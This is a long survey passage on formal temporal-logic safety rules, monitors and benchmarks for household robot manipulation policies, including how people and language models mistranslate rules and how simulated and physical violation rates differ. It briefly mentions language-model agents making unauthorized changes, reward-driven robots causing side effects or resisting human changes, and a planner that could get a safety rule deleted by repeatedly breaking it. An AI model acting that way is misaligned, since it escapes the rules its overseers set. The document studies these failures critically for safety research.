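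*SafeManip* added safety text to the instructions for a version of GR00T N1.5 without retraining it. A short request to work slowly and put safety first cut the success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%, but the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 69.4%. A long prompt covering all eight hazard categories cut the success rate to 6.9% and the violation rate to 65.1%. The paper elsewhere gives a violation rate of 35.5%, not 71.8%, for what appears to be the same original policy, so the changes are more useful than the absolute rates. The changes are still discouraging, because a policy that completes so few tasks may have fewer violations simply from doing less.

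### Understanding, planning and acting

Zhan and colleagues first published SENTINEL in October 2025 and later added models from 2026. They test a language-model agent at three levels:

1. **Understanding.** The model translates an English safety rule into LTL, and a program checks whether the result is logically equivalent to the correct formula.
2. **Planning.** The model writes five plans for each of 91 tasks in VirtualHome, and a program checks them against the rules before anything moves.
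3. **Acting.** The model chooses actions in 211 scenes in AI2-THOR, with five trials per scene. A program merges the trials into a tree and checks all the branches.

The rules include never putting anything sharp on a seat and never having a flammable object next to a fire source that is on. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Safe and successful runs |
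| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 96.5 | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 | 91.2 | 26.9 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 91.9 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 89.9 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 86.5 | 30.7 | 15.2 |

Zhan and colleagues write that a model must understand the rules correctly to plan safely. The evidence for this in their results comes mainly from the small models, which did badly at both. Among the five larger models, skill at translating rules was a poor predictor of safe action. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best translations and plans but was safe in only about a third of its runs, while GPT-5.5 ranked fourth in translation and had the most safe runs.

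The drop from about 90% safe plans to between 27% and 67% safe runs is also hard to interpret, because the two levels use different simulators and tasks. Some of the drop comes from execution. A plan may be reasonable while the coordinates the model supplies put a phone next to water or a lit candle near paper, and checking the plan's steps would not reveal this.

Models that received camera images tended to be safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was safe in 55.1% of runs with images and 30.7% without. But the version with images chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, while the text-only version had to commit to a whole sequence in advance, so the feedback could explain the improvement as well as the images could. The safest model with images, Gemma 3, avoided violations in 77.3% of runs but succeeded in only 30.5%. Without an engagement rate, we can't tell how much of its safety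 came from inaction.

Formal verdicts were also useful as feedback. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its behavior up to three times, using either counterexamples from the temporal-logic checker or comments from the same model acting as a judge. The share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 14.6 percentage points with counterexamples and 8.5 with the judge's comments. The judge had misjudged nearly 83% of unsafe runs, calling them safe or blaming the wrong part.

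The quality of this feedback depends on the formulas. One example in the paper, G(knife held → next cut), requires a robot holding a knife to make a cut at the next step. This may suit a recipe, but a robot putting the knife away in a drawer would violate it, and the checker would return that harmless run as a counterexample.

### What a failure search can take from the audits

Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence of safety. These audits use formal specifications, but their results are observed rates for particular policies in scenes the designers chose. These results can show which rules a policy breaks and roughly how often in those scenes, but not how often it would break them in a real kitchen.

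The two audits of manipulation policies use LTLf, which gives only a true-or-false result, so a search for violations has no margin to reduce. SafeVLA-Bench uses STL, which does provide margins. HazardArena, another 2026 benchmark, pairs safe and unsafe versions of a scene. According to Peng and colleagues, it assesses safety using individual events or a vision-language model, without temporal logic.

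The lack of a margin matters least where policies fail often. Fine-tuned π0.5 broke the rule in 30 of 78 Jar runs, so an engineer can collect plenty of counterexamples by running the existing scenes. The recorded violations would also be good starting points for finding milder conditions under which the policy still fails.

Every simulated run has the same verdict in Clutter, where a search would be most useful. If the monitor recorded the largest tilt in each run, a search could start from the scenes where an object came closest to toppling.

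## Studies of people and language models reading and writing formulas

A monitor enforces the formula it receives, even if the person who wrote it made a mistake. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a talk at which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Two of the researchers attended the talk, and the incident prompted them to study how common such mistakes are.

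### Translating in both directions

They used answers from 90 students to develop their questions, then tested three more groups: 57 students, 29 researchers who had seen the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel of colored lights. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, aloud |
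| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). A formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first moment of a trace. If someone writes the knife rule as "holding → distance ≥ 0.30" without the G, the monitor checks it only at the start, when the robot is probably still empty-handed, so almost every run passes.

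Others added an operator, a mistake that could turn the kitchen's jar rule into G(jar on table) U (jar closed). If the jar starts open, this formula requires it to stay on the table for the whole run, even after the robot closes it. A failure search would then report every successful run as a violation.

Researchers also had trouble with "exactly once". Four of their answers followed a pattern that would be F(pressed ∧ next G ¬pressed) for a stove button. A robot that presses the button five times satisfies this formula, because no press follows the fifth.

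*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, covers LTLf, the version that the manipulation benchmarks use. Participants also matched traces, which means deciding whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. The figures are again shares of wrong answers.

| Group | Matching traces | Formula to English | English to formula |
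| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 students in an LTLf course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students in the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, ordinary LTL, before any lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students in the beginners' course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows don't show that researchers are worse than students. In every row, though, matching traces was the easiest task and writing formulas was the hardest.

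### "Until" and "if" in the kitchen

In the 2022 study, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud misread "until" as not requiring the second event to ever happen. Two of the researchers made the same mistake. A reader who makes it would think that (jar on table) U (jar closed) lets a robot leave the open jar on the table forever.

Readers could make the opposite mistake with Peng and colleagues' plain-text files, where U means weak until. A reader who applies the standard definition of U would conclude that the robot closed the jar in every run without a violation, including runs where it did nothing.

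Some people also think the first condition has to end when the second begins, so the jar would have to leave the table as soon as it is closed. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk about a tutoring program for the logic, presents this reading alongside the correct one.

Readers can also overlook vacuous satisfaction, where an "if" formula holds because its condition is never met. One question in the 2022 study asked for a translation of a formula requiring that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, but the formula also allows a light that never comes on. Someone who makes the same mistake with G(pan hot → distance to child ≥ 1 m) would take a pass as evidence that the robot kept a hot pan away from the child, even if the robot never lit the stove.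 Tools can detect vacuous passes, but Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

### Deciding whether a specification is good enough

A reviewer of a safety specification has to decide whether every run that satisfies it would be acceptable, which is harder than translating it. For example, a robot can satisfy the sensible-looking rule G(holding → distance ≥ 0.30) by throwing a knife at a person from a meter away, because the rule stops applying when the knife leaves the gripper.

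Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this kind of judgment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plan could satisfy it and still lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

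On average, the participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time could have expected 50%.

The experiment compared the raw formula, indented English text and a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder, though all were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

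People usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted those that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reviewer of the knife rule could make the same mistake by approving it after picturing only a robot that carries the knife carefully.

Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (correlation 0.28). But the familiar group was very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. With only 13 people in that group, the test could have missed a small difference in confidence. Still, an expert's confidence seems a poor guide to which formulas need rechecking.

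Household reviewers might do better, because the game was new to everybody and experts rarely check specifications by hand. But familiarity with kitchens may not help much. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the specification language Z, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when formulas referred to real things.

Attempts to make formulas easier to read have had mixed results. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) includes a survey about a robot arm sorting blocks, in which 25 people with technical backgrounds understood a hierarchical form of LTLf faster and more accurately than the standard form. The researchers excluded people who did badly on the objective questions, so the result is little evidence about readers who struggle with the logic. In *STL: Still Tricky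 Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to help people validate STL policies better by using active learning, a standard teaching method, but overall accuracy was still not high.

### Three ways a translation can fail

If people write formulas badly, language models could write them instead. Suppose the instruction is "Don't let go of the knife until it is in the drawer", and the correct formula is (holding) U (in drawer). A translation can fail in three ways:

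- **Syntax:** The model writes "(holding) U" and leaves out the second part. A parser rejects it immediately.
- **Meaning:** The model writes (in drawer) U (holding). The parser accepts it, but it is a different rule.
- **Grounding:** The formula is correct, but the program computes "in drawer" from the knife's center, so a knife with its handle sticking out counts as inside.

Four recent systems generate temporal logic for household or tabletop tasks. *NL2SpaTiaL* (Luo and colleagues) translates English sentences. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) translates an instruction and a camera image into a formula that guides a robot arm. The other two check the decisions of language-model planners. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) corrects a plan before the robot carries it out, and *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) derives rules from earlier runs.

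| System | Input | Output | Test set | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NL2SpaTiaL | English sentence | SpaTiaL | 150 sentences at each of three nesting depths | 99.2%, 92.6% and 73.0% match the reference formula |
| STeP | Instruction and image | STL | 49 tabletop tasks with added constraints | 80% completed without a violation |
| VerifyLLM | Description of a household task | LTL | Plans for VirtualHome tasks | Similarity to a reference plan of 0.183, where 1 is identical |
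| LogicGuard | Records of finished runs | LTL | 100 simulated household tasks | 72% completed, compared with 47% without it |

Only the first result measures whether the formulas are right.

### What the accuracies measure

Luo and colleagues' model first writes a tree in which each operator has its own node, with its time interval and the parts it applies to. A program checks the tree, for example that every "until" has exactly two parts, and then converts it into a formula. Any tree that passes gives a formula with correct syntax, so the remaining errors are mainly errors of meaning, such as swapping the two parts of an "until".

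The tree helps most with deeply nested formulas. The best fine-tuned model matched 73.0% of the deepest formulas with the tree and 58.7% when it wrote them directly. GPT-5.2, a general model that has since been superseded, was given five examples. When it wrote formulas directly, it matched 73.9% of the shallow ones and 18.0% of the deepest. With the tree, it matched 42% of the deepest.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would handle real instructions. The researchers generated the formulas first and turned them into English with fixed templates. A language model then paraphrased the sentences, with the formulas included in its input. Each sentence therefore has a definite meaning and explicit time intervals, which an instruction like "Handle knives carefully" lacks. Each set of 150 sentences also contains only 30 different logical structures. On the other hand, if the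 comparison with the reference is literal, it would count "never not p" as a wrong translation of "always p". Zhan and colleagues' translation test avoids this by accepting any logically equivalent formula.

Torshizi and colleagues evaluate the robot's behavior. Their system completed 39 of the 49 tasks (80%) without violating a constraint, while a version that used a cost function in place of STL did so on 20%. This is good evidence that explicit formulas help a robot comply, but it doesn't show how many formulas were correct. A failure could come from a bad grasp, and a wrong formula can go unnoticed. For example, if the instruction requires a distance of 0.30 m but the formula requires only 0.20 m, a robot that happens to stay 0.50 m away still passes.

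In VerifyLLM, a standard tool called Spot checks the syntax of each formula, and the language model tries again up to three times if there is an error. The paper's own example shows what such a check misses. For "Heat water, add tea, serve", the formula is

F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve)

A robot that serves an empty cup, then adds tea and finally heats the water satisfies the formula. This mistake in the formula would hardly affect the reported score, because the plan-checking step takes only the list of propositions from the formula and leaves reasoning about order to the language model. Grigorev and colleagues found that removing the translation into logic lowered similarity to the reference plan only from 0.183 to 0.178, while removing the language model's check lowered it to 0.072.

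In LogicGuard, a language model proposes formulas after a run, and a program blocks actions that break them. Each formula has the form "whenever this condition holds, the next action must, or must not, be that one". Gokhale and colleagues measured task completion. They applied the method to failed tasks for up to two rounds, so part of the gain in completion may come from the extra attempts.

Two of LogicGuard's design choices would be risky for safety rules. First, it proposes a rule only if the rule's condition occurred in a recorded run. This avoids rules that never apply, but the system can't write a rule about a child near the stove until that has happened in a recorded run. Second, it deletes a rule that the planner tries to break too often, so a planner that kept trying to carry a knife past a child could get the rule against it removed. The framework also accepts rules written by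 experts, but the household experiment used only generated ones.

None of the four results isolates grounding errors. The sentences in *NL2SpaTiaL* use abstract object names, and STeP reads object positions directly from the simulator in its 49 tasks. LogicGuard comes closest, because its most common failure on household tasks was a vocabulary that couldn't express the rule. LogicGuard treats every object separately, so a formula requiring one of four plates in each of four boxes would have to list all 24 acceptable arrangements. A logic with quantifiers, such as "for every box, there is a plate", would avoid the list.

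Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), who also build a translator, warn that language models often produce incorrect formulas that need extensive validation. People who validate the formulas by reading them would be doing the task that participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did badly.

### Judging runs instead of formulas

People could avoid reading formulas by labeling example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and letting a program find a formula that fits. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents such a method for LTLf, in which a teacher only labels traces and answers questions in plain language.

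For the jar rule, a program might need to determine whether the person wants the strong or the weak until. It could show the person a run in which the robot leaves the open jar on the table and does nothing. If the person accepts the run, the strong until is wrong. If each answer rules out half the remaining candidates, ten answers are enough to pick one formula from about a thousand.

The low error rates for matching traces give this idea some support. But participants in those surveys checked a trace against a formula they were given, which is different from judging a run by an unwritten norm. The three people who watched Kress-Gazit and colleagues' robot pour ice disagreed about whether it had succeeded, and a single wrong label can eliminate the correct formula.

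Some rules also depend on things that people can't see. A grip of 15 N and one of 40 N may look the same on video, so labels from video work better for rules about order and position than for force limits.

Choosing which runs to show is also difficult. Mensah and Kress-Gazit note that researchers commonly test a policy from hundreds of starting conditions and can't watch every rollout, so they suggest using robustness to pick the interesting ones. This works only if the formula is roughly right. If the knife rule is missing its "always", the score depends only on the first moment of each run, so it can't identify a run in which the blade later passes close to somebody.

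It therefore seems better to choose some runs to test for mistakes that people are known to make. For the pan rule, a reviewer could watch one run in which the pan never gets hot, one in which the robot does nothing, and one in which it keeps its distance at first but later brings the hot pan close to the child. The reviewer would label each run before seeing the monitor's verdict, and any disagreement would point to an error in the formula, the grounding or the label.

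## Checking the same rules on physical robots

Even a correct formula needs accurate predicates. The monitor in *SafeManip* computes them from simulator state that the policy never observes. On a physical robot, the monitor has to get the same quantities from sensors, whose measurements have errors and delays.

| What the knife and grasp rules need | In the simulator | On a physical robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
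| Whether the object is a knife | The object's name | Object recognition from camera images |
| Distance from the blade to the person | Exact positions and shapes | Tracking of the knife and the person's whole body |
| Whether the fingers touch the knife | Contact list | Tactile sensors in the fingers |
| Whether the knife moves with the gripper | Its position and orientation in every frame | Tracking of an object that the fingers partly hide, or slip sensors |
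| Whether the gripper is opening | Joint positions | The gripper's own joint sensor |
| Whether something supports the knife | Contact list | A drop in the load on the wrist, confirmed by a camera |
| Grip force | Force at each contact | Force sensors in the fingers |

Only the gripper's joint sensor carries over to a physical robot almost unchanged. Errors in the other measurements can make the thresholds unreliable. *SafeManip* counts an object as slipping if it moves more than 3 cm relative to the gripper between two frames. If each camera estimate can be off by 2 cm in any direction, a firmly held knife can appear to move 4 cm and be counted as slipping.

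The settling rule is even more sensitive to position errors because its speed limit is 1 cm/s. At 20 frames a second, an error of 1 mm in each position can make a motionless jar appear to move at 4 cm/s. Comparing positions 2 seconds apart reduces the speed error to 1 mm/s, but then the monitor can miss a jar that rocks and returns to the same place.

When the gripper hides the knife, a monitor could use the robot's model of the scene. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a system that predicts how a planned action will change a 3D scene and then updates the scene for the next instruction. A monitor should use only the parts of such a model that observations have confirmed. If it accepted an unconfirmed prediction that the knife is in the drawer, it would be checking the robot's plan instead of what the robot did.

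### When the error is larger than the margin

Suppose the blade must stay at least 0.30 m from the person, and a camera measures the distance as 0.38 m. The measured margin is 0.08 m, but the tracking error can be up to 0.10 m. The true margin is therefore between −0.02 and 0.18 m, so the verdict is undecided.

*Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) computes robustness with such ranges instead of single numbers. The knife run described at the start had margins of 0.50, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.32 m. With an error of ±0.10 m, these become ranges of 0.40 to 0.60, 0.15 to 0.35, −0.02 to 0.18 and 0.22 to 0.42 m. For "always", the program takes the smallest lower end and the smallest upper end, which gives −0.02 to 0.18 m for the whole run. It can treat a missing reading as a very wide range, whereas interpolation would fill the gap with a single number that could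 be wrong.

A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict even when a reading is missing or imprecise. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) uses the values true, false and unknown, with the usual rules for combining them. If the knife is definitely tilted too far, "distance and tilt are both acceptable" is false even when the distance is unknown.

A monitor can also fail to reach a verdict when the answer is certain. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) points out that this can happen with monitors based on ordinary robustness, because robustness can underestimate the true margin. For example, a rule might allow a knife in either the left or the right half of a drawer. If the knife's center is measured 1 cm right of the middle, with an error of up to 5 cm, the robustness is only 1 cm. This is smaller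 than the possible error, so the monitor can't reach a verdict, even though every possible position satisfies the rule.

Delays add to the error. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the blade moves towards them at 0.25 m/s, an image that is 0.1 seconds old overstates the distance by almost 0.19 m, more than twice the 0.08 m margin.

A live robot should probably slow down or stop when the result is "undecided". It would then require a measured distance of 0.40 m to guarantee an actual distance of 0.30 m, and would make more unnecessary stops. A researcher estimating a violation rate should count undecided runs separately, because counting them as either violations or passes would bias the estimate. If the measurement error has no firm upper limit, the probabilistic predicates described earlier fit better.

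### RTAMT and the Robot Operating System

Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a software library that computes STL robustness while a system runs. It connects to the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software through which a robot's programs exchange messages under named topics. The monitor is one more program on the robot:

1. An engineer writes the formula and names the topic that carries each variable.
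2. The monitor subscribes to those topics and stores the latest message from each.
3. At a fixed rate, it computes the robustness of the formula.
4. It publishes the result under a topic of its own, where a program that can stop the arm could read it.

In the slowest configuration they tested, each sample took about 0.5 milliseconds to process, which is fast enough for a robot that records a sample every 50 milliseconds. The engineer still has to provide the signals. Mensah and Kress-Gazit built their tool because RTAMT and similar monitors require signals as input, which someone must first compute from the simulator's state. On hardware, computing them includes all the tracking and recognition in the table above.

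When a rule refers to future events, RTAMT rewrites its formula to delay evaluation until all the necessary data have arrived. It scores the distance rule immediately, but it scores the settling rule 7 seconds after each release, which is soon enough to count violations but too late to prevent them.

RTAMT can also distinguish a system's inputs from its outputs, which helps detect vacuous satisfaction. Suppose the knife must tilt by no more than 30° whenever a person is within 1 m. The person's distance is the input and the tilt is the output. If the person never comes closer than 1.4 m, the "output robustness" is infinite, which shows that the run didn't test the tilt limit. If the person is 0.9 m away and the knife tilts 12° too far, ordinary robustness could be −0.1, based on the distance, while output robustness is −12, based on the tilt.

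The service-robot test used Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled robot with one arm, but in a simulator. Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote one rule for the whole robot and one for each main part of its software:

| Part | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Whole robot | It stays more than 0.3 m from obstacles, other agents and prohibited areas |
| Perception | Errors in estimated positions fall below 0.1 m within 5 seconds |
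| Planner | The planned path stays more than 0.2 m from everything the robot has perceived |
| Controller | The robot returns to its planned path within 5 seconds |

In a normal run, all four scores stayed positive. The researchers then gave the planner wrong waypoints, and the robot hit a desk. The planner's score became negative before the whole robot's did, and the other two stayed positive, so the scores correctly showed that the failure began in the planner.

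This is a useful way to diagnose a fault, although the demonstration covered only one fault. Using it in a home would be difficult because the rules for the whole robot and for perception need true positions, which came from the simulator. A laboratory could get these from a separate motion-capture system, but a home kitchen doesn't have one. Without true positions, only the planner and controller rules can be checked, and both can pass while the robot drives into a desk because its camera-based estimate of the desk's position is off by half a meter.

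### Embedding Temporal Logic

Embedding Temporal Logic, which Kapoor and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids estimating positions by using the image-based predicates mentioned earlier. A pretrained network turns each camera image into a vector, and a predicate is true when the current image's vector is close enough to that of a reference image. An engineer can supply several reference images for one predicate, such as pictures of a gripper holding a cup, and the monitor uses the nearest. Temporal operators combine the predicates as usual.

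The threshold for "close enough" comes from recordings in which the correct answer is known. One option is to choose the threshold with the best F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of reported frames that are correct) with recall (the share of true frames that the monitor reports). The other option uses conformal prediction to avoid missed detections:

1. In each recording, find the frames in which the predicate is really true and take the largest distance among them.
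2. Sort these distances. For 19 recordings and a permitted error of 10%, choose the 18th smallest as the threshold.
3. In a new recording from the same distribution, the monitor then catches every true frame with a probability of at least 90%.

This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. In a simulated driving task, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

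On three simulated arm tasks, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two methods that detect unusual images. It did well at stacking blocks (0.897) but poorly at sorting them (0.593). The researchers also tested it on recordings of physical arms from DROID, a large public dataset, but not on a live robot. On five tasks with several phases, it averaged 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a small vision-language model. It identified the correct order of phases in four of the five tasks.

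A separate DROID test used 10 recordings for calibration and 15 for evaluation, all containing a grasp followed by a release. It bears directly on the grasp rule, and the results were much worse:

| Predicate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding | 0.721 | 0.750 | 0.666 |
| Released | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.258 |

Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The reported figures imply that the monitor marked almost every frame as a release. It still scored perfectly at detecting that a release followed a grasp, but a release predicate that is almost always true would do so on any recording where the monitor detects a grasp.

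With this release predicate, the drop formula in *SafeManip* would treat nearly every accidental drop as a deliberate release. The simplest fix is to determine "released" from the gripper's joint sensor, which Kapoor and colleagues used to get the correct answers in this test. Images seem more useful for predicates that have no dedicated sensor, such as whether the drawer is open.

Many monitors on physical arms use no formula. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) separates monitors with explicit logical specifications from those that look for known failures or unusual behavior, and the monitors it cites for physical one-arm and two-arm tasks are of the second kind. They can stop a robot that behaves strangely, but they can't check a stated limit. For example, a detector trained on a policy's usual behavior would not flag it for always carrying a knife 20 cm from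 people, even if the rule required a greater distance.

### The same tasks in simulation and on a Franka arm

Peng and colleagues directly compared violations in simulation and on physical robots, using their three strongest fine-tuned policies on one task each from Clutter and Cabinet. They shortened the Cabinet task to end once the drawer was open and its path clear, so the robot didn't have to put anything inside.

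Each of the three policies ran each of the two tasks 30 times in the original scene and 30 times in changed scenes, 15 with a recolored target and 15 with the objects moved. This gave twelve conditions and 360 runs in simulation, and the same number on the physical arm. Each cell in the table shows the simulation result first and the physical arm result second, both out of 30.

| Task and scene | Policy | Successes | Safe successes | Runs with a violation |
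| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clutter, original | π0.5 | 24 / 26 | 24 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
| | π0 | 23 / 20 | 23 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 10 / 4 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 18 / 27 | 18 / 13 | 0 / 17 |
| | π0 | 15 / 18 | 15 / 8 | 0 / 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, original | π0.5 | 13 / 16 | 12 / 16 | 6 / 4 |
| | π0 | 9 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 12 / 21 |
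| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 8 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 4 / 19 |
| | π0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 9 / 4 |

Across the twelve conditions, the correlation between simulation and hardware was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. Overall, 13% of simulated runs and 34% of physical runs had a violation.

The largest gap between simulated and physical results was in the changed Clutter scenes. In simulation, the policies completed 41 of 90 runs, and none of the 90 had a violation. The physical arm completed 49 of 90, but 28 of those successes were unsafe, and 53 of the 90 runs (59%) had a violation. If the simulated runs were independent, the violation rate in simulation is below about 3.3% at 95% confidence, but that bound does not apply to the physical arm.

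Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is, because simulated and physical tests ranked the policies identically by safe success in all four groups. But safe success depends heavily on whether a policy can do the task at all. If we rank the policies by violations alone, the simulator orders six pairs, all in Cabinet, and the physical results agree on only two. In the changed Cabinet scenes, the order was completely reversed. GR00T had the fewest violations on the physical arm there, but it completed only 3 of 30 runs, and the counts don't show how often it touched anything.

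The near-zero correlation is reason enough not to use these simulated violation rates as estimates of physical ones, but it is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. Even if the twelve conditions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.5 to 0.6. The simulator also produced no violations in any of the six Clutter conditions, so only the six Cabinet conditions could show whether physical violations rise with simulated ones.

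The correlation also does not show that simulated failures are unrealistic. In Cabinet, GR00T sometimes knocked over the object in front of the drawer before opening it, both in simulation and on the physical arm. A search in simulation could therefore find kinds of failure worth testing on hardware, but it could also miss some. In this Clutter task, a search that relied on simulated violations would have found none.

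The automaton monitor scored the simulated runs, but a human operator scored the physical ones because the monitor needs simulator state. An operator could easily count a cup that slips onto the table as dropped, although the monitor would not. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. The difference in scoring, the difference in scenes and the simulated physics could each account for part of the gap.

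With fairly little effort, researchers could separate the effect of the judge by having the same operator score videos of the simulated runs without seeing the monitor's verdicts. If the operator found many violations in the simulated Clutter runs, the definitions would be the cause. If the operator also found almost none, the scenes or the physics would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also track the objects in the physical runs, so that the monitor could apply its own tilt limit to both settings.

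None of the tests in this section involved a robot working in someone's home. Peng and colleagues used one physical scene for each task and changed only the color and position of some objects. A home trial could log the robot's measured distance to people and the estimated error of that measurement. Engineers could then count violations, passes and undecided cases using the same formula as in simulation.

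## Harms that no listed rule covers

A home trial would still count only violations of the rules in its monitor. Suppose the robot carries the kitchen knife past a person and puts it in the drawer. The blade stays at least 0.42 m from the person, points away from them and moves slowly, and the robot lays the knife down flat. Every clause holds, with 0.12 m to spare on distance. But the robot has left the drawer open within a child's reach, scratched the worktop with the tip of the blade and parked in the doorway.

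A failure search would discard this run as safe. The score also wouldn't guide the search toward a worse version, because it doesn't change when the scratch is deeper.

Robots already cause harms of this kind. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) shows three failed episodes: a garden cart tips over, a bedside cabinet falls and drops its lamp into a gap between furniture, and cut food scatters into a sink. In *RoboQuest* (2026), which tests AI agents on searching rooms and handling objects, side effects made up 7–13% of all errors. That figure includes only successful actions that disrupted something the task depended on, so a scratched worktop wouldn't count.

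### Why lists stay incomplete

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two formulas, one about painting an object and one about moving it. If a program paints an object blue and then moves it, the formulas don't imply that the object is still blue. The program needs another formula, a "frame axiom", stating that moving an object doesn't change its color. With M actions and N properties, a designer has to write almost M × N frame axioms, or nearly 15,000 for a kitchen with 30 actions and 500 properties.

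Logicians have largely solved this technical problem with a default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. The rule helps a robot predict the results of its actions, but it doesn't help a designer list harms. For example, a robot using the rule will predict that dragging a knife across a worktop leaves no mark, unless someone has specified that knives can scratch worktops.

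The designer also has to decide which changes matter, and that depends on context. Taking a cup out of a cupboard exposes the shelf underneath, which is relevant if the robot is cleaning the cupboard but not if it is making tea. Some philosophers think no set of rules can capture relevance in general.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from rewards and is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there may be many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. If the reward doesn't penalize that damage, the robot may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

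Rules that are sensible individually can also cause harm together. Suppose one rule forbids the robot to move while anyone is within 1 m, and another forbids it to let go of the knife before the knife is in the drawer. If the robot stops in a doorway because someone wants to get through, it will stand holding the knife for as long as the person waits. Checking the rules for contradictions wouldn't reveal this, because the robot is satisfying both.

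### Forbidding every other change

The most direct remedy is a clause that forbids all changes the task doesn't need. For every object x outside a list of permitted ones, it could require

G(distance of x from its starting position ≤ 0.02 m)

This clause catches none of the three harms in the knife run. It misses the open drawer because the drawer has to be on the permitted list, the scratch because the worktop doesn't move, and the blocked doorway because the clause doesn't apply to the robot. A stricter version would compare the whole scene before and after the run and allow only the knife's position to differ. It would catch the open drawer and the blocked doorway, as well as the scratch if the simulator models surface damage.

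The stricter version forbids too much. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). It would also violate the clause by turning off a forgotten burner or standing by while somebody ate an apple. Amodei and colleagues point out that if designers turn the clause into a training penalty, the robot may even try to stop people from changing things. They add that the result depends on how the program represents the scene. A spinning fan, for example, can count as constant or as constantly changing.

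The idea works better in software, where a program can record every change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies which changes the user has authorized in each of 201 simulated office tasks and checks for any others. Eleven language models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. Nothing keeps such a record in a kitchen, and few people could list every change they would accept there.

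### Penalties for lost options

Another approach penalizes the robot for closing off possibilities, whatever they are. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty βd from the reward at each step, where β is a weight and d is the relative reachability measure:

d = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

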